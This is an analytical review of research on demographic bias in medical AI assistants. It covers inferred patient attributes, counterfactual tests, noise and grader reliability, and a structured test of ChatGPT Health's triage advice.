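A wrong inference can lead the assistant to apply the wrong age threshold for screening. If Linda Tran took her surname by marriage and has no Asian ancestry, she has a diabetes test five years before the guidelines suggest one. If a woman adopted from Vietnam is called Linda Miller, the assistant may tell her to wait until she is 35. With the risks in the earlier example, each mistake reduces the patient's expected benefit by the same amount, equivalent to finding 50 fewer cases per 10,000 patients.

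A missed diagnosis is much worse than a false alarm. The woman with a true eGFR of 52 could go without treatment that would protect her kidneys, and the reassuring result might stop her from asking a doctor. A man whose eGFR is calculated as 52 when it should be 69 would worry and have a repeat test, which would usually reveal the mistake.

Wrong guesses can also insult people and make them trust the assistant less, even when the medical advice is sound. The model that Zaman and Garimella tested cited women's technical skill as evidence that they were men, and Nigerians' and Pakistanis' skill as evidence that they were British or American. Someone who learns that an assistant reasoned this way has grounds to doubt its other advice. If the assistant doesn't disclose its guess, it avoids the insult, but the patient can't correct the mistake.

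If an assistant saves the wrong sex or age to its memory, it can repeat the mistake in every later conversation. For example, it could record a user who asks about their father's prostate as an older man. Early guesses are riskier for some users. Zaman and Garimella's model needed an average of 37% of the chat history to settle on the right answer for the women it correctly identified, compared with 21% for men.

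An assistant that drafts notes for doctors could copy its guess about a patient's demographics into the medical record. Unless the record also stores the guess's source, the next doctor or program can't tell that a machine inferred it from a name.

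## Experiments that state the patient's identity

A medical AI assistant can misuse a patient's sex, race or income even when it has the correct information. Researchers test for this by stating the attribute outright, which rules out errors in inferring it, and comparing the advice that different patients get for the same illness. The advice often changes, but many of these tests cannot show whether a change is a mistake, a correct adjustment or random variation.

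### How the counterfactual test works

A counterfactual test changes only the patient's apparent identity. The researcher starts with a written case, such as a 54-year-old with chest pain and a normal heart tracing, and asks the model what to do. The researcher then adds a label such as "low-income" or "Black woman", leaves everything else alone and asks again. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) gives the recipe as a formula:

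x_ij = x_i ⊕ c_j

Here x_i is the original case, c_j is one added phrase, and ⊕ joins them. One phrase is "Insurance Status: Uninsured; no coverage for medical services." The symptoms, vital signs and examination findings stay the same, so if the model consistently rates uninsured patients as less urgent, the phrase is the cause.

### When the answer should change

It is tempting to count every change as bias, but correct advice sometimes depends on age, sex or ancestry. The kidney equation and the diabetes guideline discussed earlier give examples of both kinds:

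| Case | What the researcher changes | Should the answer change? |
|---|---|---|
| Creatinine of 1.2 at age 60 | Man to woman | Yes, the eGFR falls from 69 to 52 |
| Creatinine of 1.2 at age 60 | White to Black | No, the 2021 equation ignores race |
| Healthy person with a BMI of 24 asks about a diabetes test | Age 30 to age 36 | Yes, testing starts at 35 |
| Healthy 30-year-old with a BMI of 24 asks about a diabetes test | White to Asian American | Yes, a doctor should consider a test now |
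| Severe abdominal pain | High income to low income | No, a scan is equally useful |

A test that requires identical answers would mark an assistant as biased for answering correctly in three of these rows. An assistant that told both the man and the woman that their eGFR was 69 would pass, although the woman's result suggests kidney disease.

A better test sets the correct answer for each version of the case in advance, so it can catch an assistant that wrongly changes its answer or wrongly keeps it. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) states that its method measures only how sensitive a model is to an attribute, because relying on demographics is sometimes appropriate.

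A change in the assistant's answer is an error if the evidence contradicts it or gives no reason for it. It is justified if evidence supports both its direction and its size. It counts as neither if it is random or if the experiment gives no way to judge it.

### From the first chatbots to reasoning models

In mid-2023, researchers asked ChatGPT, GPT-4, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude nine questions about race and medicine, five times each. Physicians had based the questions on discredited race-based formulas and on false beliefs that an earlier study had found among medical trainees. All four chatbots gave some race-based answers.

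When a question about calculating eGFR didn't mention race, ChatGPT and GPT-4 sometimes included it anyway and justified this with the old claim that Black people have more muscle mass. For lung capacity, all four chatbots left race out of the calculation unless the question mentioned it. When researchers asked about a Black patient's lung capacity, one GPT-4 answer put normal values 10–15% below those of white people. The chatbots also made up several kidney and lung equations.

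The kidney answers were wrong, because the national task force had already told US laboratories to use the race-free equation. The lung answers are harder to judge, because the American Thoracic Society had only just recommended race-neutral equations and some official rules still required the old ones. The invented equations were wrong for every patient. The bad answers often appeared in only some of the five attempts, so researchers who asked only once could have missed them.

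In a 2024 study, Zack and colleagues changed only a patient's race or gender and found that GPT-4's diagnoses and treatment recommendations changed. It recommended advanced imaging less often for Black patients. They also asked it to write example patients with 18 diseases. For 12 of the diseases, at least one racial group's share of those patients differed from US statistics by more than 20 percentage points.

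*Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models* (Docking, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated this second exercise with OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which reason in writing before they answer. Across 36,000 example patients, o3-mini misstated at least one racial group's share by more than 20 percentage points for 14 of the 18 diseases, and DeepSeek-R1 did so for 16. For the median disease, o3-mini overstated the share of Black patients by 44 points and DeepSeek-R1 by 31, compared with 15 for GPT-4.

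These errors concern how common diseases are in each group, not the advice models give. A model that always describes the most typical patient will exaggerate even a real difference. If 55% of people with a disease are Black, for example, it will describe a Black patient every time. In a sample of its reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 justified its choices with phrases such as "more prevalent in" and never used an actual rate. A model that used the same exaggerated associations to diagnose real patients would rely too heavily on race, but Docking and colleagues did not test whether this happens.

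### Nine models and 1,000 emergency cases

A team led by Mahmud Omar at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai ran the largest counterfactual test in medicine and published it in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025. According to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?*, the researchers gave nine models 1,000 emergency department cases, each repeated with 32 patient backgrounds, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations.

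A smaller first run shows how the test worked. Omar, Soffer and colleagues (2024), in *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models*, had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 500 cases, and two physicians checked 200 of them. The researchers made 24 versions of each case, one with no label and 23 with labels for race, gender identity, income, housing or sexual orientation. Nine other models then answered four multiple-choice questions about each version, which makes 432,000 answers. The researchers turned the answers into scores and compared each label's average with that of the unlabelled case:

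| Question | Models with significant differences | Example, compared with the unlabelled case |
|---|---|---|
| Is the case urgent? | 2 of 9 | Gemma 2 9B scored unhoused patients 3.0% higher |
| How much testing does the patient need? | 4 of 9 | Qwen 2 72B scored high-income patients 7.4% higher |
| Should the patient go home or into hospital? | 7 of 9 | Phi-3.5-mini scored unhoused patients 13.6% higher |
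| Does the patient need a mental health assessment? | 9 of 9 | GPT-4o scored unhoused patients 73.3% higher |

Across all nine models, stating that a patient was Black, Native American, transgender or unhoused added only about 15 to 18 "urgent" ratings per 1,000 cases. The experiment gives no way to tell whether these extra ratings were errors or justified. These patients would be seen sooner, which is the opposite of the usual fear.

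In the full study, the models more often recommended CT or MRI scans for high-income patients and more often recommended no further tests for low-income patients. These differences were errors, because income might affect which drug a patient can afford, but it does not affect what a scan would find. The experiment doesn't show whether the models recommended too many tests for high-income patients or too few for low-income patients.

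Admitting unhoused patients more often could be justified in some cases, because recovering on the street is dangerous. To judge whether it is justified, researchers would need to know how often doctors would admit the same patients.

The most striking differences were in mental health. Mad in America's *AI Medical Advice Biased Against Marginalized People* quotes the researchers as saying that models recommended mental health assessments for some LGBTQIA+ patients "approximately six to seven times more often than clinically indicated". *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes the same figure as a comparison with other groups, a weaker claim because the models might recommend assessments too often or too rarely for every group. It also reports that the full study's differences remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons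 and that neither clinical reasoning nor guidelines supported them.

*New Model, Old Risks?* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) reran the test on GPT-5 with 500 cases and 32 labels. GPT-5 recommended mental health screening in 100% of cases for several LGBTQIA+ labels, compared with 41–73% for GPT-4o with comparable groups. For patients with those labels, the label alone decided the answer, whatever had brought them to the emergency department. A higher rate of depression in a group could justify asking its members about their mood more readily, but not referring all of them. GPT-5 also recommended less advanced testing for several marginalised groups, and overall it did no better than GPT-4o.

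The pattern also appears outside emergency care. Levartovsky, Omar and colleagues (2025), in *Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology*, gave ten models 100 cases of digestive illness, varying each case across 33 patient labels. After correction for multiple comparisons, the models were more likely to recommend mental health care for patients labelled low-income (odds ratio 1.49), unemployed (1.48) or Black and unhoused (1.63). If the models referred 20% of unlabelled patients, an odds ratio of 1.63 would mean referring about 29% of patients labelled Black and unhoused. The study shares three researchers and much of its method with Omar's emergency study, so the two results are not fully independent.

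### When the symptoms leave room for doubt

Background rates should matter more when the symptoms are ambiguous. Bayes' rule shows why:

odds after reading the case = odds before × strength of the evidence

Suppose a doctor is deciding whether a patient has anorexia or depression. Among similar patients, the two are equally common in one group, while depression is three times as common in another. If the symptoms favour anorexia by 1,000 to 1, the probability of anorexia is 99.9% in the first group and 99.7% in the second. If the symptoms fit both illnesses equally well, the probabilities are 50% and 25%. A model that used correct background rates would therefore give nearly everyone the same diagnosis when the symptoms are clear, but would diagnose the two groups differently when they are not.

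*Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders* (McCalla, Li and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern in ten models from five developers, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers wrote 1,152 cases, half with clear anorexia and half with vaguer symptoms, and varied six patient attributes. The models diagnosed anorexia in almost every clear case. In the vaguer cases, they diagnosed it in 46.4% of answers about Asian patients, 25.4% for White patients, 15.6% for Black patients and 7.4% for Latine patients. They diagnosed depression in 71% of answers about Latine patients, 62% for Black patients and 24.8% for White patients.

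The pattern is reasonable, but the differences are probably too large. The odds of a depression diagnosis were more than nine times as high for a Latine patient as for a White patient with the same symptoms, and the study offers no evidence that real rates differ by that much. Doctors are also known to miss anorexia in men, racial minorities and poorer patients, so a model trained on past diagnoses would learn to miss it too.

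Other results are harder to explain by the models' use of background rates. The models diagnosed anorexia less often in women (17.5%) than in men (29.8%), although it is more common in women. They did not diagnose depression in any of the 720 answers about White women. Such a uniform result from ten models is surprising, and someone should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on that result.

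TechTarget describes a test of AI models on ten psychiatric cases. The models' diagnoses were fairly consistent, but their treatment plans often changed when the case stated or implied that the patient was Black.

### How much of the change is noise

Language models often change their answers when someone rewords a question without changing its meaning. Yang and colleagues measured this with 919 cases from medical exams. DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer in 14.9% of cases when they swapped the patient's gender, and in 14.1% when they paraphrased one sentence instead. The two rates are statistically indistinguishable, so the 14.9% rate is not evidence that the model is especially sensitive to gender.

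Counting changed answers also doesn't show whether the changes favor one group. Suppose 15 of 100 answers change when the patient is described as a woman instead of a man. If eight of the new answers recommend more care and seven recommend less, women get about the same care as men on average. If one recommends more care and 14 recommend less, women get less care than men.

Yang and colleagues then reanalysed an earlier study that had found that gender and writing style affect models' treatment decisions. When they used paraphrases as the baseline, only 5 of 120 tests remained significant, about as many as chance would produce. Their method can detect bias, since it found a consistent gender bias when models guessed people's occupations from short biographies.

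This objection is weaker against Omar's main findings because they compare average scores over hundreds of cases, where random changes mostly cancel out. It still has some force when labelled cases are compared with unlabelled ones, because adding any phrase might push a model's answers in one direction. Comparing high-income with low-income patients is safer, since both versions contain a label.

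The objection is much stronger against *Beyond Accuracy* (Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi, 2026). The researchers put a short introduction, such as "A 45-year-old Black male presents with", in front of 150 medical exam questions and tested six models. Of 5,400 answers, 1,097 (20.3%) differed from the answer to the question without the introduction. But the researchers compared each answer with a single baseline and used a setting that makes answers vary from run to run, so the models might have changed many of their answers if asked the same question twice.

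Some introductions contradicted the case. One version began "A 45-year-old white male presents with a 25-year-old woman", then described the woman's double vision. The medical model MedGemma changed its answer to this question for four of the six introductions, but not for Black or Hispanic men. A doctor might rank the possible causes differently for a woman of 25 and a man of 45, so even a correct model could have changed its answer. Other questions were about statistics and had no patient. The 20.3% therefore doesn't measure how often the models made errors or how often a different answer was justified. Purkayastha and colleagues call their experiment a stress test and warn that it does not isolate the effect of race or sex.

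Horiuchi, Tatekawa and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology*, avoided several of these problems. They used 286 published radiology cases with known diagnoses, so they could check whether each answer was right. They excluded 44 others involving diseases much more common in one sex, such as breast and gynaecological conditions, because a patient's sex is real evidence when diagnosing them. They gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash eight versions of each case, combining four racial or ethnic groups with two sexes, and asked for each diagnosis three times.

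The researchers found 14 significant differences in 288 comparisons between groups. With the usual 5% cut-off and no correction for multiple comparisons, about 14 would appear by chance if there were no bias, so the results don't support their conclusion that the models were biased. GPT-5's accuracy on written descriptions was between 80.5% and 82.3% for every group and every way of asking. The diagnosis was the same for every version of a case, so a true difference in accuracy would be an error, but these differences look like noise. The cases had been online for years, so the models had probably seen many of them in training, and this could also make their answers steadier than they would be with new patients.

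### Artificial labels and unreliable graders

A label at the start of a short case stands out more than it would in real life. Doctors often mention a patient's sexuality or income in a summary only when they think it matters, so a model may have learned to treat such a mention as a sign that it is relevant. The word "bisexual" at the start of an exam-style case about a sprained wrist could have a larger effect than the same word deep in a long medical record, so the effects in Omar's study could be larger than they would be in a hospital. The tests also used the models directly, without the instructions and stored memories that a product such as ChatGPT Health adds.

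Results vary by model. In the first run of Omar's study, only two of nine models rated urgency differently by group. In the eating disorder study, all ten models diagnosed depression more often in Black patients than in White ones, but the odds ratio ranged from 2.7 to 11.7. A hospital therefore cannot assume that a finding about one model applies to the model it uses.

The result can also depend on which model grades the answers. Multiple-choice answers are easy to count, but researchers often use another language model to judge free text. In *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2025), three models read the same answers to mental health questions and decided whether each one advised the patient to see a doctor, manage at home, or get tests or see a specialist. Their average agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.118. Kappa is 0 when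 graders agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 when they always agree, and researchers usually want at least 0.6.

Raw agreement can hide this problem. Two of the graders gave the same verdict on tests and specialists for 97.6% of answers, but only because both nearly always said no. Their kappa was zero, so they did not agree on which answers were the exceptions.

Two graders' ratings led to opposite conclusions, both statistically significant, about whether patients who wrote with few details were more likely to be advised to see a doctor. Neither gender nor race significantly affected the advice in this study. Purkayastha and colleagues reported 3,128 signs of stereotyping in their models' explanations, but GPT-4o-mini alone identified them and no clinician checked them, so the count could change considerably with another grader.

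### Whether better instructions help

The simplest remedy is to change the model's instructions. *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, a review of earlier studies, found this approach promising. In Omar's 2025 study, it reduced bias in 67% of cases for GPT-4o, according to UCSF's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias*. The other third of cases did not improve, and a reduced bias may still be large. In the GPT-5 study, a prompt cut the share of answers in which the model accepted an invented medical detail from 65% to under 8%, but that is a different problem from demographic bias.

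Asking a model to reason step by step is less clearly useful. Horiuchi and colleagues found ten significant differences between groups with a basic prompt, four when they told the model to repeat its diagnosis ten times and reconcile the results, and none when they told it to think step by step. They suggest that step-by-step reasoning may reduce bias. But chance alone would produce about five differences under each prompt, and comparisons based on the same answers are correlated, so uneven counts are not surprising. The models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 reason step by step but still wrote stereotyped example patients, and Docking and colleagues suspect that the reasoning may have made the stereotypes worse.

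Telling a model to ignore all demographics could also remove justified differences, such as the effect of sex on an eGFR. A more precise instruction would name the attributes that matter for the question and tell the model to disregard the rest. Researchers could test it with pairs of cases in which they know the answer should change and pairs in which it should not.

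## Experiments in which the patient's identity is never stated

A patient like Linda Tran gives an assistant her name and writes in her own way, but does not state her demographic attributes. Experiments that also leave the patient's identity unstated are therefore the most directly relevant to inferred attributes. Researchers keep the medical question the same and vary details such as the user's name, an earlier conversation, or the spelling, tone or language of the message. If the advice changes, the model either guessed an attribute and acted on it or reacted to the words themselves, and most of these experiments do not show which.

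### Real conversations before a medical question

*Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (Kearney, Binns and Gal, 2025) used 8,011 chatbot conversations from 1,396 people who had reported their own age, gender and ethnicity. The researchers added each of 102 medical questions to the end of each conversation, as if the same user were asking about a symptom. In a typical question, the user reported a two-day headache and asked for a yes or no on whether to see a doctor. A doctor had checked that the right answers did not depend on demographics. The researchers gave Llama 3 and Qwen3 every combination, about 817,000 per model, and recorded how likely each model was to answer "yes".

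Llama 3 treated Black and White users differently on a little under half of the questions. Both models treated non-binary users differently from men on roughly 10–20% of questions across all the subjects in the study, which also covered law, politics, pay and government benefits. A question counted as different if the average probability of a "yes" differed significantly between the groups, even if the more likely answer was the same for both. About five of the 102 questions would meet this test by chance alone, which matters little for a share near 50% but more for one near 10%.

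Across all the medical questions, both models tended to advise non-White users to see a doctor more often than White users, except for users of mixed ethnicity, who got this advice less often. Older users also got it less often than younger ones, and Qwen3 gave it less often to non-binary users than to men. The result for age is the most worrying, because the same symptom is usually more likely to be serious at 70 than at 20. The result for ethnicity is harder to judge because Kearney and colleagues compared the groups with each other and not with correct advice, so the extra referrals could be better care or needless appointments.

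The average gaps were small. For gender and ethnicity, the paper's charts show differences of roughly 0.1 or less in log odds on medical questions. A shift of 0.1 raises a 50% chance of a "yes" to 52.5%, and a 95% chance to 95.5%.

For each symptom, the researchers wrote versions with different durations and wordings, then kept the one that left the model least certain. By the same arithmetic, a small nudge has the most effect on such a question, so a random sample of what people ask would probably show fewer differences. Close calls are still the right place to look for harm, because there a guess about the patient can change the decision. Requiring a yes or no is a bigger departure from real use, where an assistant would normally explain which signs to watch for and might ask a follow-up question. That could shrink a gap or create a new one.

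Some users may have stated their age or ethnicity in the earlier conversation. Kearney and colleagues did not check for this, but Neplenbroek and colleagues report that such mentions are very rare in these conversations. The vast majority of the Black participants also came from Africa. If their conversations revealed where they lived, it could have been medically justified for a model to treat some of their symptoms differently, because a fever is more urgent where malaria is common. Part of the gap between Black and White users may therefore be due to the countries they lived in.

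### The topic of the earlier conversation

Neplenbroek and colleagues largely repeated the test with three newer open models, a second set of conversations and 50 questions per subject. Medical and legal questions produced the fewest significant differences between groups. Where a difference was significant, the two groups furthest apart got different answers to fewer than 1.5 questions in 50 on average, and to 2.5 at most. But the share of "yes" answers could differ by up to 50 percentage points between two individual conversations.

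The topics users had discussed predicted the advice much better than their demographics did. Users who had discussed abortion, pets or adventurous holidays were more likely to be told to see a doctor, and those who had asked for creative writing or help with relationships were less likely. Nobody has a good explanation for the effect of pets, but people in Europe and the Americas talked about pets more often than others and were also told to see a doctor more often. A gap between groups can therefore arise even if the model infers nothing about users' demographics.

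When the researchers added topic to their statistical model, the influence of demographic features fell by only about 14%. Telling the AI models not to base their advice on the user's characteristics helped only with political questions. An assistant could avoid the problem by answering each medical question without access to unrelated earlier chats, but it would lose useful facts, such as a pregnancy the user mentioned last week.

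### Typos, tone and missing gender markers

Another way to run the experiment is to alter the patient's message without changing the medical facts. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) made nine such changes. They swapped or removed the patient's gender, added hesitant or dramatic phrases, inserted typos, extra spaces or exclamation marks, and put the text in capitals or lower case. Typos and extra spaces represented patients with limited English or little computer experience, and hesitant phrases represented people with health anxiety.

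Four models, including GPT-4 and the medical model Palmyra-Med, replied to 61 cancer patient messages written by GPT-4 and 147 posts from a medical forum on Reddit. Another language model labeled whether each reply recommended managing at home, seeing a clinician, or getting a test or other resource. The researchers also sent the unaltered messages several times to measure how much the advice normally varied, and counted only changes beyond that.

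The altered messages changed the advice on whether to manage at home about 7 percentage points more often than repeating the question did. Dramatic language had the largest effect, at 13 points. Removing gender markers and adding typos each had an effect of about 7 points, though for typos the increase in advice to reduce care was too small to distinguish from zero. On average, wrong advice to stay at home became about 4 points more common. Overall accuracy on these messages did not change, so a hospital that checked only that measure would have missed the shift towards too little care.

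Diagnostic accuracy did fall, by about 7%, in a separate set of 1,333 exam-style and skin cases in which a simulated patient talked to the model. Every kind of change, even putting the text in capitals, lowered accuracy by between 5% and 9%. Such a uniform loss looks more like general fragility than prejudice against any type of patient, and Gourabathina and colleagues also describe it as brittleness. According to MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments*, the team's follow-up work found that the same changes did not affect the accuracy of human clinicians.

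A model's sensitivity to changes in the text can still harm one group more than another. Most of the changes altered advice about whether to see a clinician more often for women than for men, and women more often received incorrect advice not to see one. After the researchers added extra spaces, errors were about 7% more common for women.

Gourabathina and colleagues also removed the gender markers, asked each model to guess whether the patient was a man or a woman, and compared the advice for the two guessed groups. The gaps in advice were similar to those between actual men and women. This seems to show that a model's guess about gender can change its medical advice even when the patient has not stated one.

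The evidence is weaker than it seems, because the best model guessed correctly only 55% of the time. The patients whom a model took for women were therefore not much more likely to be women than the rest, so the two groups must have differed in some other way. GPT-4 did not recommend urgent action for any of the cancer patients it took for women, possibly because it guessed "man" when a case sounded serious. The seriousness of the case would then explain both the guess and the advice. A better test would change the guess and keep the message the same, as researchers have done with models' internal estimates of their users.

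The removal of gender was also imperfect, because a small language model did the rewriting. In the paper's example of a message with the gender removed, the record still contains a gender line, which has changed from female to male.

### Patients who tell their own story

In *Same Illness, Different Voice*, Singh, Deka and Chennareddy (2026) had a language model retell 1,000 medical exam cases in three ways. The first version read like a clinician's notes. In the second, the patient described the illness along with money and work problems. In the third, the patient talked about family and tradition and used bodily metaphors. None of the versions stated the patient's race or income, and a second model checked that every original fact was still there.

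Twelve open models answered 63.5% of the questions correctly from the clinical version, 54.6% from the version about money and work, and 53.1% from the version about family and tradition. On average, the two versions in the patient's voice produced 26% more errors than the clinical version. In the clinical version of one case, a patient with dementia had no hallucinations, and most of the models correctly chose Pick's disease. In the patient's own voice, this became "I do not see phantoms or spirits that are not there". Most of the models then chose Lewy body dementia, which typically causes visual hallucinations, apparently because they mistook the denial for a symptom.

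The patient versions were more than twice as long as the clinical one, and most of them added some detail, such as a home remedy. Missing information can't be the main cause of the lower scores, because in 84 cases the version about money and work included the whole original text, and the models still scored 6.8 points lower on it. The extra material may have distracted the models. The physicians who reviewed the stories found the one about family and tradition the least realistic, and Singh and colleagues do not present the voices as accurate depictions of real communities.

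Telling the models to ignore how the patient spoke removed only 14% of the gap, mostly by making them worse on the clinical version. It worked better to have the same model rewrite the patient's story as a clinical note and then answer from the note, which halved the gap and raised accuracy on the patient versions by 3.9 points. The notes sometimes contained plausible details that the patient hadn't given. They also left out money and work by design, so an assistant that used this method for treatment advice could miss that the patient can't afford a drug.

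### The language of the message

A patient's language can suggest where the patient lives. In *Implicit Geographic Inference in LLM Medical Triage*, Wong (2026) described to Gemini 3.5 Flash, in six languages, a 38-year-old with a two-week headache, blurred vision and morning nausea. These symptoms could come from a tension headache or from dangerous pressure in the skull. Wong submitted the case 30 times in each language, then repeated the test with an added sentence placing the patient in the United States.

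| Language | Sent to the emergency room, no location given | Sent to the emergency room, located in the US |
|---|---|---|
| English | 30% | 40% |
| Arabic | 30% | 90% |
| Chinese | 20% | 97% |
| Spanish | 13% | 70% |
| Hindi | 0% | 73% |
| Japanese | 0% | 47% |

The model rated the case about equally severe in every language, at 7.7 to 8.0 out of 10, but recommended different actions. Wong suggests that the model infers the patient's country from the language and follows that country's habits. In Japan, for example, patients usually go to a clinic first. Placing the English-speaking patient in Tokyo supported this explanation, cutting the rate of emergency room recommendations from 30% to 7%. Advice based on this inference would suit a Japanese speaker in Osaka, but not a Hindi speaker who lives in San Francisco.

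Location can't be the whole explanation, because the rates for the English and Chinese messages were 40% and 97% even when both patients were in the United States. The experiment used only one case and one model, so it can't identify the other causes. It also had no doctors judge which rate was right. Wong suggests that an assistant should ask where the patient is. That question is easier to answer than one about ethnicity and more useful here.

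### Prompts that make models invent demographics

Developers who want to prevent unequal care may instruct an assistant to pay attention to equity. In August 2026, Mardian and Liu tested a side effect of such instructions in *Demographic Injection in Medical Language Models under Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion Prompts*. They gave 47 models 2,000 medical exam questions under four conditions: no added text, an irrelevant instruction, neutral advice such as avoiding common diagnostic errors, and a sentence about diversity, equity and inclusion.

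The share of answers that mentioned a demographic attribute not stated in the question rose from 0.7% without an added sentence to 33.1% with the diversity sentence. It rose in all 47 models and was far higher than with neutral advice of the same length, so the content of the sentence was responsible. Different wordings of the sentence produced rates from 14% to 56%. The leading commercial models added demographics more often than average, at 49%.

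Most of the additions were harmless. About 91% were general statements about a population, such as which groups have a disease more often, and did not describe the patient. Accuracy fell only from 72.8% to 72.0%. In total, 0.71% of answers attached an invented attribute to the patient, and only 58% of those answers were correct.

A few additions changed the diagnosis. For a 40-year-old woman with a painless swelling in her neck, Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly chose silent thyroiditis. With the diversity sentence added, the model considered how common thyroid diseases are in "Black and Hispanic women", although the question gave no ethnicity, and chose Hashimoto's thyroiditis instead.

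According to the language model that judged the answers, invented demographics changed 2.4% of them, nearly always to a wrong option. That would lower accuracy by about 2.4 points, but it fell by 0.8. Either the diversity sentence also corrected some other answers, or the judge wrongly attributed some mistakes to demographic remarks. Mardian and Liu describe their figures as cautious minimums, which is hard to reconcile with such a small drop.

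This experiment measures something different from the others, because the model may write about race only because it was instructed to, without inferring anything from the patient's words. The result is still a reason to be wary of using a general instruction about fairness to correct bias based on inferred attributes. A doctor who reads the answer may also assume that a demographic detail in it came from the patient's record.

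### Names and chest symptoms in newer models

Most of the models in these experiments are small, open or old. In a more recent, informal test from 2026, GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5 received requests for help with chest symptoms under names that included Emily, Greg, Jamal, Lakisha, Wei and Maria. In all 40 responses, the models took the symptoms seriously and told the user to get them checked.

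Other parts of the test suggest that such models can make a guess about a user without using it. One simulated user talked about Aspen and boarding school, and another about double shifts and an apartment that was hard to heat. Both then asked the same question about a salary. Gemini recommended about $147,500 to the first and $145,000 to the second, though it later estimated the first user's income at $800,000 to $1 million and the second's at about $85,000. Writing style did change the models' suggestions for books and travel. Perhaps developers have trained the models to keep guesses out of advice where using them would look like discrimination, but the test can't confirm that.

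The result on chest symptoms is encouraging, but it rests on only 40 responses spread over three models and at least six names, or about two for each combination. A model that wrongly reassured people 7% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of giving no such answer in 40 tries. For a single name, with about seven responses, the same would be true of a 35% error rate.

Chest symptoms are also an easy question. Any competent assistant tells anyone who has them to seek care, because missing a heart attack is so dangerous.

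Names are a weak cue as well. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) compared six ways of conveying identity to seven models, using questions on medicine, law, pay and other subjects. For each cue, it tested for differences by age, gender and ethnicity in eight sets of questions, or 24 comparisons. A name in the system prompt, the hidden instructions that a model reads before the conversation, produced a significant difference in one of the 24. Real conversation histories produced significant differences in nine comparisons, and users stating the attribute outright produced them in 20. A test that uses only names can therefore miss differences in how a model treats groups when it responds to other cues.

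The direction of a difference can also depend on the cue. Weeber and colleagues found that models advised older people to see a doctor over 10 percentage points more often than younger people, but only when the prompt stated their age. Kearney and colleagues found the opposite using real conversations. Tonneau and colleagues calculate that the result of a study with a single cue would have a 32% chance of contradicting the majority of cues about which group did better for race, and a 23% chance for gender.

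Larger studies of newer models give mixed results. In the experiment by Tonneau and colleagues, GPT-5.2's health answers did not depend on the race it guessed. However, GPT-5's mental health advice still changed sharply with a stated demographic label.

### How to tell improvement from easy questions

The easiest way to check for progress is to give older models the same questions. If Llama 3 also recommends care for every patient with chest symptoms, whether named Emily or Jamal, the test provides no evidence of progress. If Llama 3's answers vary by name and the newer model's don't, there has been some improvement.

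Researchers should also include cases where the decision is close, such as Wong's headache case, and have doctors judge them in advance. Close cases require many more responses. If a model sends 50% of one group to a doctor and 40% of another, researchers need nearly 400 independent answers per group to detect the difference reliably. Researchers should let the model reply in its own words, as it would to a patient, and convey identity through conversations and dialect as well as names.

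A model that sends everyone to a doctor treats all groups the same, so equal answers alone would not prove that a model had improved. A better test would include symptoms that people can safely manage at home, as well as cases like Tran's, in which a stated attribute should change the advice.

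## What has been observed in systems people use

Most experiments so far have tested models directly, not the products that patients use. Evidence from deployment comes from tests of live products, data from real accounts and records of care. Testing a live product with invented patients shows how the finished system behaves, but not who uses it or what they ask. Data from real accounts can show both, although users differ in many ways besides race and sex. Only records of care can show whether anyone was harmed.

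### A test of ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health on January 7, 2026, and researchers at Mount Sinai began testing it two days later. For *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) wrote 30 medical scenarios, each in one version with symptoms only and another that added test results. They made 16 variants of each of the 60 cases. The variants changed the patient's race and sex, added an obstacle to getting care, such as poor insurance, or added a friend's opinion about how serious the symptoms were.

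ChatGPT Health had to choose among monitoring at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24–48 hours, and going to the emergency room. Three physicians had used clinical guidelines to set the right answers in advance. In half the cases, they accepted either of two neighbouring answers.

In 33 of 64 answers about emergencies (52%), ChatGPT Health told the patient to see a doctor within 24–48 hours instead of going to the emergency room. These answers covered only two illnesses, a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin makes the blood acidic. Of the 33 errors, 28 were about asthma. In a further run with four textbook emergencies, including stroke and severe allergic reaction, it told the patient to go to the emergency room all 128 times.

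The researchers also measured how each change to the message affected the advice:

| Change to the message | Clear cases: advice not urgent enough | Borderline cases: advice differed from the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| No race stated → Black | 14.3% → 17.0% | 9.6% → 7.1% |
| Man → woman | 14.3% → 17.0% | 7.5% → 9.2% |
| No obstacle to care → obstacle | 17.0% → 14.3% | 7.1% → 9.6% |
| No friend's opinion → friend's opinion | 17.9% → 13.4% | 3.3% → 13.3% |

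Only a friend's opinion had a statistically significant effect, and only in borderline cases. For race, the data are consistent with an error rate for Black patients anywhere from 8 percentage points lower to 14 points higher. If it were 14 points higher, the product would wrongly tell 14 more of every 100 Black patients with urgent needs to wait.

The evidence on race is even weaker than the total of 960 answers suggests. The clear cases in the table produced 35 errors, and 28 came from the asthma scenario, which ChatGPT Health got wrong in almost every version, so race could have made little difference there. The whole gap between the groups comes from the version of the ketoacidosis scenario with laboratory results, where ChatGPT Health made the error for four of eight Black patients and one of eight patients with no stated race. The other 30 errors were split evenly between the two groups.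 If race had no effect, a split at least as uneven as four to one would still happen about 28% of the time.

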